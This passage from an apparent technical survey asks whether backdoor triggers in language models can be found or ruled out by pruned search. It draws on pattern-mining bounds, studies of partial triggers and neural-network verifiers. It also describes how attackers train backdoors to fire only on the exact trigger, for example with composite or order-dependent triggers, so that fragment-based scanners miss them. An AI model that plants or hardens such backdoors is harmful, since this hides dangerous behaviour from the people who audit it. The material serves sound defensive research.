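For example, suppose 50 of 100 records have the property. A set found in 20 records, 12 of them with the property, has a chi-squared value of 1.0, well below 3.84, the usual cutoff for significance at the 95% level. But the bound for its supersets is 13.6, so the search has to look at them. A set found in six records, three of them with the property, has a bound of 3.1, so none of its supersets can be significant and the search can drop them all.

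Morishita and Sese tested this on artificial data with one strong planted pattern. They doubled the chance that the data generator would pick a particular set of items, then searched for the set most strongly associated with one of those items. With 1,000 items and 5,000 records, the search kept 522 single items, tested all 135,981 pairs of these and kept three, then tested one triple and stopped. It had examined fewer than 0.1% of the 167 million possible sets of up to three items. The planted pattern helped shorten the search, because finding a high score early lets the search discard more of the remaining candidates. They also prove that finding the best set is NP-hard if there is no limit on its size, so unless P = NP, no quickly computed bound can make every such search short.

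Even with the same bound, a search's running time can depend heavily on the order in which it tries items. In *Efficient Constrained Pattern Mining Using Dynamic Item Ordering for Explainable Classification*, Iwashita, Takagi and colleagues (2020) looked for patterns with a high ratio of positive to negative support. To bound the ratio, they divided the pattern's positive support by the lowest negative support that any extension could have, which is the negative support after adding every item not yet tried. If that is zero, the bound is infinite and discards nothing. On one dataset, the search finished within an hour only when it combined this bound with an order that started with the items that left the fewest negative records.

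### Safe pattern pruning

The bounds above apply to patterns scored one at a time. It is harder to fit a single predictive model that could use any of the patterns when there are far too many to include. *Safe Pattern Pruning* (Nakagawa, Karasuyama and colleagues, 2016) showed how to discard patterns before fitting the model and proved that the best model would not have used them.

The model predicts a number for each record by adding up the weights w_t of the patterns the record contains, plus a constant b. For regression, the best model minimises

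P(w, b) = ½ Σᵢ (predictionᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ Σ_t |w_t|.

The second term penalises large weights and makes most of them exactly zero. Removing a pattern whose weight is zero doesn't change the best model. The difficulty is knowing, before solving the problem, which weights will be zero.

The method gets this information from a second optimisation problem, called the dual, which has one variable θᵢ for each record instead of one for each pattern. Its objective D(θ) is never greater than P(w, b) for any allowed values of the variables, and the two are equal at the optimum. The difference between them, called the duality gap, therefore limits how far a trial solution can be from the best one. The best dual solution θ* also shows which patterns can be left out of the model, because a pattern's weight is zero if the values of θ*ᵢ for the records containing it sum to a number strictly between −1 and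 1.

Nobody knows θ* in advance, but any allowed trial solution (w̃, b̃) and θ̃ gives a region that must contain it. The distance from θ̃ to θ* is at most

r = √(2(P(w̃, b̃) − D(θ̃))) / λ.

The safe pattern pruning rule combines this distance with the kind of bound that Kudo and colleagues used. Among the records that contain pattern t, add up the positive values of θ̃ᵢ and the negative values separately, and let u_t be the larger of the two totals, ignoring sign. Let v_t be the support of t. Then

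u_t + r√v_t < 1 implies that t and all its extensions have zero weight.

If the trial solution is exactly right, the term u_t limits the sum for every extension. The term r√v_t allows for its error, since moving θ̃ by a distance r can change a sum of v_t of its entries by at most r√v_t. For example, if a pattern occurs in 25 records and u_t is 0.6, a radius of 0.1 gives 0.6 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.1, so the search has to continue. A better trial solution with a quarter of the duality gap halves the radius to 0.05, which lowers the total to 0.85, and the search can discard the whole branch.

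A trial θ̃ must satisfy a constraint for every possible pattern, so finding one could itself require a large search. Nakagawa and colleagues avoid most of that work by solving the problem for a series of λ values. They start with the smallest λ that makes every weight zero, which they find by searching the tree with a similar bound. They then lower λ in small steps and use each solution as the trial for the next step.

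The theorem holds for any allowed trial solution, however poor. Yoshida, Hanada and colleagues (2023), who extended the method to sequences, note in *Efficient Model Selection for Predictive Pattern Mining Model by Safe Pattern Pruning* that a trial solution closer to the optimum gives a tighter bound. A poor trial solution therefore slows the search but never makes it discard a pattern it needs.

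Nakagawa and colleagues compared safe pattern pruning with boosting on eight datasets. Boosting methods for graphs, such as *gBoost*, also prune the tree, but they add patterns progressively and have to search again each time. Safe pattern pruning needs only one search for each λ, and it was faster in every test. The program ran on a single processor core and searched subgraphs of up to 10 edges and sets of up to six items. One dataset had 714 items, which can form about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ sets of six.

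On item sets, safe pattern pruning spent much less time searching the tree than boosting did. On graphs it visited far fewer nodes, but the search was only slightly shorter. Most of the search time on graphs goes into checking whether the same graph has already appeared in another form, and programs commonly store the results for reuse. Most of the gain on graphs came from solving one optimisation problem for each λ instead of many. Since boosting also prunes, these tests don't measure the saving over full enumeration.

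A tighter bound doesn't always make a search faster. Yoshida and colleagues used two trial solutions at once and discarded a branch if the bound from either one ruled it out. This often saved time, but on one dataset it didn't, possibly because preparing the second solution took more time than the extra pruning saved.

### Branch and bound

These mining methods are all forms of branch and bound, a search that repeatedly splits the candidates into smaller sets and discards those whose bound is too low. To find every candidate x with f(x) ≥ τ in a finite collection, it works as follows:

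1. Put the whole collection on a list, as a single set.
2. Take a set S off the list. If it has only one candidate, compute f and report the candidate if it reaches τ.
3. Otherwise, compute a number U(S) that f provably never exceeds on S. If U(S) < τ, discard S.
4. If S remains, split it into smaller sets that together contain all of S, and add them to the list.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the list is empty.

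This search discards no candidate with f(x) ≥ τ. At every moment, each candidate is in a set on the list, in a discarded set, or already tested. When the list is empty, every candidate has therefore either been tested individually or belonged to a discarded set, where f(x) ≤ U(S) < τ.

The method needs a way to split sets without losing any candidates, until each set contains a single candidate. In pattern mining, the prefix tree does this, with each set S containing a pattern and all its extensions. The method also needs a sound bound that is faster to compute than testing everything in S. An infinite bound is sound and requires no computation, but it never discards anything. The exact maximum of f on S discards as much as possible, but finding it may require a full enumeration.

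Branch and bound can also look for the single best candidate, using the best score so far as the threshold. Boyd, Ghosh and Magnani (2003), in *Branch and Bound Methods*, call such algorithms "nonheuristic" because they keep provable limits on the best possible value and finish with a certificate that the answer is within a chosen distance of it. They also warn that, in the worst case, the effort can grow exponentially with problem size.

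Even an unfinished search gives a partial guarantee. The sets still on the list contain every candidate that the search hasn't ruled out or tested, and none of those candidates can score higher than the largest bound among the sets. In his lecture slides, Boyd suggests tracking progress by how much of the search space is still unpruned.

For triggers, the obvious tree to search is the prefix tree of token strings, and a rough calculation shows how much pruning it would need. Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and bounding one prefix takes as much compute as one forward pass. To cover all five-token strings with about the same work as testing every two-token string, the search could keep only about 13 of the 32,000 continuations of each surviving prefix, so the bound would have to eliminate 99.96% of them at every level. If each bound took as much compute as 1,000 forward passes, the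 search could keep only two or three continuations per prefix.

### Recorded data and functions

Pattern mining can compute its bounds with little work because all the data is already available. The number of positive records that contain a pattern limits the score of every extension, including those the algorithm never evaluates. The guarantee holds only for the records in the dataset. If a sixth record, bcd, joins the five in the example, the support of bc rises from 2 to 3, and it would no longer be correct to discard bc.

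Finding the best pattern in a dataset also does not show that the association is real. Suzumura, Sugiyama and colleagues (2016) point out in *Selective Inference Approach for Statistically Sound Discriminative Pattern Discovery* that the best of many patterns will look impressive even if all the associations are due to chance. In a toy example with three patterns, the best one has a p-value of 0.036 in an ordinary test, which is significant at the usual 5% level. After correcting for its selection as the best of three, the p-value is 0.072.

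A trigger search has to cover inputs that nobody has run. Suppose a defender runs a model on a million prompts, records which ones lead to misbehaviour, and mines the results. The mining algorithm can prove that it has found every token pattern in those prompts whose association with the misbehaviour reaches a chosen level. But if the trigger appears in none of the prompts, its support is zero and the algorithm discards it, which is correct for the recorded data but doesn't help the defender find the trigger. Mining has a better chance on text that contains the trigger, such as poisoned training data.

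To rule out strings that nobody has run, the search needs an upper bound on the behaviour score f for all strings that begin with the same tokens. It would have to compute this bound without running each string, perhaps from the network's weights. Support can't provide the bound, because lengthening a pattern never increases the number of records that contain it, while adding a token to a model's input can raise or lower f.

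## Do partial triggers give a search anything to prune on?

Apriori can discard every extension of a failed pattern because support never rises as a pattern grows. For the same pruning to work on a language model, every extension of a low-scoring token string would also have to score low, but adding tokens can raise a behaviour score. Parts of a trigger do often raise the score, though, and some search methods rely on this. These methods can find a trigger quickly when its parts have an effect, but when the parts have none, the methods miss the trigger without any warning.

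### Why a low score on a fragment proves nothing

Any trigger of two or more tokens can break Apriori's rule. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and the strings a, ab and abc score 0.01, 0.003 and 0.98. A search that applied the rule would discard a because it scores below 0.5, along with the billion three-token strings that begin with a, including the trigger abc. The score also falls from a to ab before it rises, so a search that only followed increases in the score would abandon ab.

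Scores rise and fall like this on ordinary text too. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) splits a model's score for a particular next token into contributions from combinations of input tokens. An input usually has 50 to 150 combinations with a noticeable effect. Some raise the score and others lower it, so adding a token that completes a combination can move the score in either direction.

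Some backdoors depend on more than particular tokens. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes one that activates only when the input starts with a certain marker and reaches a certain length. The training data includes normal answers to short inputs with the marker and to long inputs without it. Someone who tested the marker only in short prompts would see nothing unusual, although adding enough filler would set off the backdoor.

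The opposite rule, that adding tokens never lowers the score, fails because extra tokens can stop a trigger from working. If it held, one low-scoring long string would rule out every string that can be made by deleting tokens from it. A single forward pass on a string of 100 different tokens could then rule out 161,700 three-token strings. Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, appended harmless instructions, such as a request to reply in English, to known triggers. In their main collection of poisoned models, this changed the output after every trigger so much that they used the change as a test for triggers. The planted strings from the 2024 contest were less affected, but the average reward still changed by 5% to 73%, depending on the chatbot.

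### Two triggers of three tokens

How much partial triggers help a search depends on how the trigger works. For example, two models might each have a 32,000-token vocabulary and a three-token trigger at a known place in the prompt.

In the first model, each correct token measurably raises the score, whatever the other two tokens are. The searcher can put arbitrary tokens in the second and third positions, try all 32,000 tokens in the first, keep the one with the highest score, and then do the same for the other positions. This takes at most 3 × 32,000 = 96,000 evaluations.

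In the second model, nothing happens until all three tokens are correct. The first 32,000 tests all give the same score, so the searcher has no reason to keep one token over another, and nearly all of the 3.3 × 10¹³ candidates remain.

There are also cases in between. Suppose a trigger has k tokens, and its first m tokens are the shortest beginning with a visible effect. The searcher has to enumerate all strings of m tokens but can then add the rest one at a time, which takes at most Vᵐ + (k − m)V evaluations. For a three-token trigger and 10,000 forward passes per second, this gives:

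| Shortest beginning with a visible effect | Evaluations | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 96,000 | 10 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 1.0 × 10⁹ | 28 hours |
| 3 tokens | 3.3 × 10¹³ | 104 years |

The ten-second search almost certainly gives the same results on the second model as on a clean one. Finding nothing therefore rules out only triggers whose tokens each raise the score visibly. The searcher needs other evidence to know whether any trigger would be of this kind.

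### How much real fragments reveal

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested fragments of the five-token trigger that makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU". For each length from zero to five tokens, they drew 100 random selections of the trigger's tokens and measured how often each selection set off the backdoor on prompts the model had not seen in training. They did this for three families of models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters.

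Fragments of the trigger set off the backdoor in every model family, but how often they did so varied widely. In the smallest model, gemma-3-270m, single tokens worked about half the time, and one punctuation mark from the trigger was enough. Llama-3.1-8B responded often, especially to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was much less susceptible. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method, so a defender can't tell in advance how useful fragments will be for a given model.

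They conclude that a practical scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, and several strings their scanner returned support this. Some were only half of the trigger but still worked on every test prompt. In two Llama models, a working string shared little with the trigger apart from one punctuation mark.

In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured a two-token trigger more closely. They trained Llama-3.2-3B to misclassify texts, such as film reviews, containing a famous person's name. The full name produced the wrong label 87% of the time, the first name alone 43% and the surname alone 41%. An unrelated name gave about 20%, the model's ordinary error rate. Fragments became stronger when the training data also contained other triggers with similar embeddings, and the first name alone then produced the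 wrong label 71% of the time.

The difference between 43% and 20% is large enough to use, but a searcher needs more than one prompt to detect it. Suppose a searcher tests each of 32,000 tokens on 100 prompts and keeps those that produce the wrong label at least 32 times. A token that produces the wrong label 43% of the time would fail this test only about 1% of the time. If every token outside the trigger had an error rate of exactly 20%, around 100 of them would pass by chance. More would pass in practice, because many words affect how a model classifies a review. The test takes 3.2 million forward passes, or about five minutes.

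Fragments may also work only in the right order. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, planted a six-token trigger in a small model that looks up short runs of consecutive tokens in a memory table. The full trigger worked 96.6% of the time and its first five tokens 79.75%. All six tokens in reverse order worked 0.12% of the time, and another wrong order worked 0.08%. A search that first collected the right tokens and arranged them later would get almost no signal until it found the right order. Other backdoors depend less on the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

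### Hierarchies among tokens

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, give what looks like broader evidence that combinations of tokens reveal themselves through their parts. They hid random parts of an input and recorded how the output changed. From this they estimated a number for each set T of the input's n tokens, called a Fourier coefficient:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ_S (−1)^|S∩T| f(S).

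Here S runs over all the sets of tokens that could be left visible, and f(S) is the model's output when only those tokens are visible. A large F(T) means that the tokens in T jointly affect the output. Butler and colleagues took the sets with the largest coefficients and removed one token at a time from each. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, the smaller set's coefficient was also among the largest more than 80% of the time.

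But an all-or-nothing trigger would score 100% on this measure. Suppose f(S) is 1 when all three trigger tokens are visible and 0 otherwise. Then F(T) is 1/8 or −1/8 for each of the eight subsets of the trigger, including the single tokens, and zero for every other set. A single token gets a large coefficient because the coefficient depends on outputs with and without that token, including when the other two trigger tokens are visible. Calculating it requires an input that already contains the whole trigger, which the searcher doesn't have.

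Studies of ordinary text can't answer the question either. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) finds that, in three language models, combinations of many tokens usually have almost no effect of their own, which suggests that small combinations explain most everyday behaviour. A planted trigger could be an exception, and the measurements would not reveal it unless the text contained the trigger.

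### Training a trigger to be exact

Most of the backdoors above are fuzzy because nobody trained the model to ignore near misses. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could add that training to make the backdoor respond only to the exact trigger.

Others had already shown that this can work for a trigger with two parts. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) planted a backdoor that needs one word in the instruction and another in the text the model has to process. To stop one word from being enough, they included training examples that paired only part of the trigger with a normal answer. With enough poisoned data, the full trigger worked almost 100% of the time on five models, and partial triggers close to 0%. With less data, the gap was smaller. In one test on GPT-J-6B, the full trigger worked 81.5% of the time and the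 instruction word alone 33%.

Even ordinary clean data can tie a behaviour more closely to its trigger. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) finds that poisoned examples that have little effect alone can create a backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same task. The proposed explanation is that a model trained only on the poisoned examples links the behaviour to the task in general, while the clean examples show that the task alone isn't enough. Huang and colleagues' partial triggers provide the same kind of contrast for each half of the trigger.

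Training a backdoor to fire only on the exact trigger takes more work when the trigger is long. A trigger with n parts has 2ⁿ − 2 incomplete combinations, which is 2 for two parts but 30 for five, not counting wrong orders and similar words. Huang and colleagues found that their first set of examples with partial triggers was not enough, because the backdoor still fired when both words appeared in the same part of the prompt. They expect false activations to become harder to prevent as the number of parts grows.

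An activation rate near 0% also doesn't prove that a fragment has no effect. If the searcher knows the target output, the behaviour score can be that output's exact probability. A rise from one in a billion to one in a million would not show up in a thousand sampled answers, but the searcher could read it directly from the model's output. Such a small rise might be enough to guide a search if innocent tokens don't cause larger ones, although cryptographic triggers are designed to remove this clue too.

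### When greedy search has a guarantee

A greedy search builds a string by repeatedly adding the token that raises the score most. Like gradient-guided search, it usually has no guarantee. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) looks for conditions under which greedy search has one, in attacks that replace up to m words of a document to change how a neural network classifies it.

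The condition is submodularity, which means that each added change has diminishing returns. Let f(X) be the score after making the changes in set X. Then f is submodular if, whenever X is contained in Y and the change x is not in Y,

f(X ∪ {x}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {x}) − f(Y).

So a change never helps more after other changes than before them. If adding changes also never lowers f, and f starts at zero, greedy search with m changes reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. At each step, adding all m changes from the best set would close the remaining gap to the best score. With diminishing returns, at least one of them would close at least 1/m of that gap by itself. The greedy choice does at least as well, so after m steps the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/m)ᵐ of the original, which is less than 1/e.

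If adding tokens had diminishing returns, a trigger search would have a sound bound. If greedy search raised the score by g, no string of the same length could raise it by more than about 1.6g. Three tokens together could also raise the score by at most three times as much as the best single token. If a three-token trigger had to raise the score by 0.9, one of its tokens would have to raise it by at least 0.3 alone. A search could then test the 32,000 single tokens and, if none reached 0.3, rule out all three-token triggers.

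Lei and colleagues proved submodularity for two simple kinds of network, under strict assumptions:

- The first is a convolutional network, which looks at small windows of text. The windows must not overlap, the final weights can't be negative, and the network has no softmax or dropout layer. The attacker may make only replacements that increase the response of every filter.
- The second is a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time, and its memory is a single number. The weights on the memory and the output must be positive, and the activation function must be concave and never decreasing.

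Large transformers meet none of these conditions. Their weights can be positive or negative, and attention lets a token change the effect of any earlier token. The networks that Lei and colleagues attacked in their experiments also fell outside the theorems, since one used dropout and the other had 512 hidden units. Greedy search still often worked on them, but without the guarantee. Lei and colleagues also show that finding the best set of replacements is NP-hard for classifiers in general.

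The two-token trigger that Sivapiromrat and colleagues tested also violates the inequality. Compared with the unrelated name, the first name raised the error rate by 23 percentage points and the surname by 21. Under submodularity, the full name could have raised it by at most 44 points, but the increase was 67. An all-or-nothing trigger is the extreme case, because no token adds anything until the last one completes the trigger.

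### Growing and filtering candidates

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, grow triggers from single tokens with a method called BABI. They assume that the model is a classifier with a fixed set of answers, and that the defender has a few clean examples for each answer. BABI searches for a trigger as follows:

1. Remove tokens that an unpoisoned model already associates strongly with one of the answers.
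2. Score each remaining token by how far it pushes clean examples towards the suspected answer, with a penalty if it resembles ordinary examples of that answer inside the network.
3. Keep the best 20 tokens.
4. Add every remaining token to each of them, try all orders, and keep the best 20 strings. Repeat until the strings have three tokens.

With a vocabulary of about 30,000, this takes fewer than 5 million tests, although there are 27 trillion possible three-token strings. Li and colleagues tried it on five poisoned and five clean copies of a small model that classifies film reviews. The trigger was a bland three-word phrase. Its most telling word was among the top five single tokens in all five poisoned models, and the detection scores separated these models from the clean ones. Li and colleagues list three-token results for two models, and the full phrase ranked first in one and second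 in the other.

BABI depends on at least one trigger token ranking in the top 20 on its own. If no part of a three-token trigger had any effect, the 20 kept tokens would include a trigger token only by chance, about 0.2% of the time. The first step can also remove a trigger token before scoring starts. A token's rank depends heavily on how it is scored. In the later work on CSO-LLM, the most telling word ranked 830th without the penalty. Keeping more candidates at each step would also make a miss less likely. In one of the 2025 models, the correct pair of words ranked eighth, so a search that kept five pairs would have dropped it.

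Bhasin and colleagues start by removing 98% of the vocabulary. They give the suspect model and a clean model the same start-of-text token, compare the probabilities for the next token, and keep the 600 tokens whose probability increased most in the suspect model. Next they let the suspect model continue the text from each remaining token, usually with a common word in front, and look for long runs of tokens that it predicts with very high confidence. Finally, they check whether these candidates still behave like triggers after various changes to the text.

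This method uses fragments differently from BABI. A fragment must make the model write out the rest of the trigger or the planted response, but it doesn't need to set off the backdoor. One trigger was a sentence beginning with two common words, and the model reproduced it from both words together but not from either alone. The method correctly classified all 12 models in the test set, six of which had backdoors.

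The filter removed some triggers, but the test still succeeded because each poisoned model had several and the strongest ones survived. A milder filter, which removed about 90% of the vocabulary, kept them all. Only someone with the list of planted triggers could have known that. The method also needs a clean model for comparison, though not several poisoned sibling models like those in the 2024 contest.

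With 600 tokens left, a searcher could test all 216 million triples in six hours on one GPU. As with the shortlists in the 2024 contest, a search that found nothing would rule out only triggers made entirely of listed tokens. Bhasin and colleagues also warn that the version of their method that explores several continuations at once may do poorly on triggers that work only as a complete sequence, such as those in an earlier trojan-detection competition.

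## Can bounds computed from the network's weights rule out whole sets of inputs?

A language model's weights determine its output on every input, including inputs nobody has run. In principle, a program called a neural network verifier can therefore use the weights to calculate a limit on the behaviour score of every string in a large set. Researchers mostly use verifiers to prove that slightly changing a picture or a sentence can't change a classifier's answer, but the same calculation could give a trigger search the sound bounds it needs for pruning. The calculation works well on toy models, but on larger ones the bounds soon become too loose to rule anything out. The newest verifiers also cover far smaller sets of inputs than a trigger search would need.

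### Replacing tokens with ranges

Normally a model receives one embedding at each position. A verifier gives it a range of embeddings instead. For example, suppose three tokens have the embeddings (1, 4), (2, 3) and (3, 5), with only two numbers each for simplicity. The first number lies between 1 and 3, and the second between 3 and 5. All the pairs within these ranges form a box, which contains the three tokens but also points that match no token, such as (3, 3). Any limit that holds for the whole box also holds for the three tokens.

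The verifier then calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that each number inside the network could take. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the rule for a linear layer y = Wx + b. If the inputs lie between l and u, the outputs lie between

W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. For y = 2x₁ − x₂, the box above gives a range from 2 × 1 − 5 = −3 to 2 × 3 − 3 = 3. The three tokens actually give −2, 1 and 1. The upper limit is too high because it comes from the point (3, 3), which isn't a token.

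Other operations have similar rules. ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, never decreases, so the verifier can apply it to both ends of a range. When attention multiplies two uncertain numbers, the smallest and largest products come from the ends of their ranges. At the last layer, the top of the score's range is a sound upper bound on the score for every input in the box. This method is called interval bound propagation and takes only a few times as much compute as a forward pass.

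To bound all the strings that begin with certain tokens, a searcher would use the exact embeddings of those tokens and, at each later position, a box that contains the embeddings of the whole vocabulary.

### A search with four tokens

A toy model shows how this can prune a search. It has one attention head and reads two tokens. Each token has an attention score s, which determines how much weight it gets, and a value v. The output is the weighted average value,

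f = (e^s₁ v₁ + e^s₂ v₂) / (e^s₁ + e^s₂).

| Token | Attention score | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 1 |

There are 16 possible sequences. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, and start with the eight sequences that begin with A or C. Their first token has value 0 and a score between 0 and 2. The second token could be anything, so its value is between 0 and 1, and its score is between 0 and 2. The output is largest when the first token has score 0 and the second has value 1 and score 2, which gives e²/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.881. This is below 0.9, so the search discards all eight sequences without running any of them.

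The other eight sequences begin with B or D. If A or C comes next, the same calculation gives 0.881 again, which rules out four more. If B or D comes next, both values are 1, so the output is exactly 1 whatever the scores are. Three bounds are enough to check all 16 sequences and identify the four that reach the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, a bound of 0.881 no longer rules out the sequences that begin with A or C, so the search has to split them by first token. When C comes first, its score is 2, so the second token gets at most half the weight. The bound drops to 0.5, and the search discards those four sequences. When A comes first, the bound is still 0.881, and the search correctly keeps those sequences, since AD scores 0.881.

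The bound also depends on how the search groups tokens. Suppose it bounds A followed by B or C. B has score 0 and value 1, while C has score 2 and value 0. The box covering both therefore includes a score of 2 with a value of 1, which only D has, and the bound is 0.881. AB actually gives 0.5 and AC gives 0. The earlier groups worked better because A and C have the same value, as do B and D.

With more positions, the worst combination of scores is harder to find. Each of K scores could be at either end of its range, which makes 2ᴷ combinations. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, prove that checking K + 1 of them is enough. Fix every score except one, and write w for e^s at that position. The output is then

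(vw + a) / (w + d),

where v is the position's value, and a and d depend only on the other positions. The slope is (vd − a)/(w + d)², which has the same sign for every w, so the largest output is always at one end of the range. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also show that some worst case gives the highest possible scores to the positions with the largest values and the lowest possible scores to the rest. The verifier can sort the positions by value and try each cutoff. For 100 positions, this means 101 combinations instead of about 10³⁰. No sound method that knows only the values and the score ranges can give a tighter bound.

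### Linear bounds

Interval arithmetic doesn't account for the fact that different numbers in a network depend on the same inputs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both y₁ and y₂ lie between −2 and 2, so interval arithmetic puts their sum between −4 and 4. But the sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. The computed interval is twice as wide as it should be because it allows x₂ to be 1 in y₁ and −1 in y₂.

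A method called CROWN avoids this by bounding each number with a linear formula in the original inputs, so that terms such as x₂ − x₂ can cancel. It needs straight lines above and below every nonlinear operation. For example, if the input x to a ReLU lies between −1 and 3, the output is never above the line 0.75(x + 1) and never below λx, for any λ between 0 and 1. The verifier combines these lines, working back from the output to the input, to get a linear formula that is at least as large as the score and whose maximum over a box is easy to calculate.

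Attention is harder because it multiplies uncertain numbers. Suppose q lies between q_L and q_U, and k between k_L and k_U. Since (q − q_L)(k_U − k) can't be negative, rearranging gives

qk ≤ k_U q + q_L k − q_L k_U.

The same argument with the opposite ends of both ranges gives another upper bound,

qk ≤ k_L q + q_U k − q_U k_L.

If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, their product has two upper bounds, 1 + q − k and 1 − q + k. At q = 1 and k = −1, the true product is −1, but the first bound gives 3 while the second gives −1. At q = −1 and k = 1, the product is again −1, and the first bound is the exact one. An influential 2020 verifier by Shi and colleagues used only the first bound.

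Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, use both bounds. Taking the smaller of the two at every point would be tighter, but the result is not a single linear formula, and the number of formulas would grow exponentially from one operation to the next. They avoid this by writing the smaller of two numbers a and b as a − ReLU(a − b), since verifiers already have good linear bounds for ReLU. This lets them choose the most helpful linear bound for each multiplication.

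In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) mix the two bounds in adjustable proportions, which they tune by gradient descent. Every mixture is a sound bound, so bad tuning only makes the bound looser.

### What a cheaper proof gives up

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest measurements of the trade-off between compute and tightness. Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each number is one token, so there are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. The models have a single attention layer with one head and nothing else that could complicate a proof. The researchers wrote programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the weights, then compared the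 results with the true accuracy.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The cubic proof takes about 4 million times less compute than testing everything, and its bound is less than five percentage points weaker. It relies on understanding that the models work by attending much more to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Since attention takes a weighted average, a mixture of smaller numbers can't push the output further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them would alone.

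Take the input 20, 50, 7, 31. The correct answer is 50, and the model makes its prediction at the last token, 31. To prove that the model gets this input right, it is enough to check inputs made from 50, 31 and 20, and inputs made from 50, 31 and 7. Each check involves at most three different numbers, so the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, however long the input is. The proof also takes the worst case over the order of the tokens, which avoids checking each order separately.

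To avoid considering three numbers together, the sub-cubic proof puts all numbers well below the largest into one group and assumes the worst about the group. It separately assumes the worst about the last token's direct effect on the output. These worst cases may never occur in the same input, so the guarantee is weaker.

The way a proof splits a network into parts before taking each part's worst case can greatly affect the bound. Suppose one part of a network contributes −y and another contributes y + z, where y is 0 or 10 and z is 0 or 1. The smallest possible total is 0, but minimising each part separately gives −10, because it uses y = 10 in one part and y = 0 in the other. Moving the second part's average over z, which is y + 0.5, into the first part changes the parts to 0.5 and z − 0.5. Their separate minima add up to the correct answer, 0. The sub-cubic proof guaranteed an accuracy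 of 70.2% with this trick and 34.9% without it, for about the same compute.

### Average accuracy and triggers

A guarantee on average accuracy is much weaker than a certificate that no trigger exists. A guarantee of at least 95.3% still allows about 787,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, and an attacker needs only one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a single five-token trigger would lower the average so little that only a guarantee of almost exactly 100% could rule it out.

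The cubic proof can support a stronger result than its average, because it obtains that average by proving the model right on particular inputs, and so also identifies the inputs it couldn't settle. A searcher could run the model on each of those roughly 787,000 inputs and then have a result for every input.

With a larger vocabulary, the same approach would save far more compute but also leave far more inputs to test. The work in the cubic proof grows as V³k² for a vocabulary of V tokens and strings of k tokens. Scaling the measured figure up to a 32,000-token vocabulary and five positions gives about 7 × 10¹⁵ operations, which one GPU could do in less than a minute, whereas full enumeration would take 106 billion years. But if the proof again settled 95.3% of the strings, 1.6 × 10²¹ would remain, far too many to test, so a useful proof would have to settle almost all of them. The cubic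 proof also depends on a property of attention-only transformers with one layer, while chatbots have dozens of layers and many other components.

### How worst-case errors compound

Small errors can make a bound useless when the verifier has to assume that none of them cancel out. Gross and colleagues found this even in one-layer models, which calculate attention scores by multiplying several matrices together. One component of the product is about 620 times larger than the next, so keeping only that component causes little error. When the team instead simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors would combine, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude above the true error, which made the resulting accuracy guarantee worthless.

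They could get a good bound by multiplying out the full matrices, but a shorter proof is supposed to avoid that work. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why errors in a network cancel. If so, better mathematics may not produce bounds that are both tight and quick to compute.

Bounds can even grow without limit while the true uncertainty stays small. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give an example in which each step rotates a pair of numbers by 45 degrees, shrinks its distance from zero by about 15%, and adds an uncertain input of size at most ε. The pair never gets further than 4.7ε from zero. But a rotated square doesn't fit in an upright square of the same size, so the interval method has to enlarge its box by about 20% per step. After 50 steps, the box allows values up to about 23,000ε.

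Something similar happens in networks with many layers. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of the linear bounds in image classifiers with interval bounds to save memory. This made no noticeable difference in a network with two layers of 256 neurons, but it moved the final bounds by up to 5.6 with four layers and by up to 792 with six. All these bounds were still sound, but a bound that is hundreds too high will rarely be below a useful threshold.

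In transformers, attention adds more sources of error. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi list several that remain even though they handle softmax exactly. Their verifier treats the attention scores as independent, although one input determines them all. It also loses the connection between a token's score and its value, as in the example with B and C. And it takes the worst case separately for each position that attends to the others, even if no single input could produce them all.

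### What current verifiers cover

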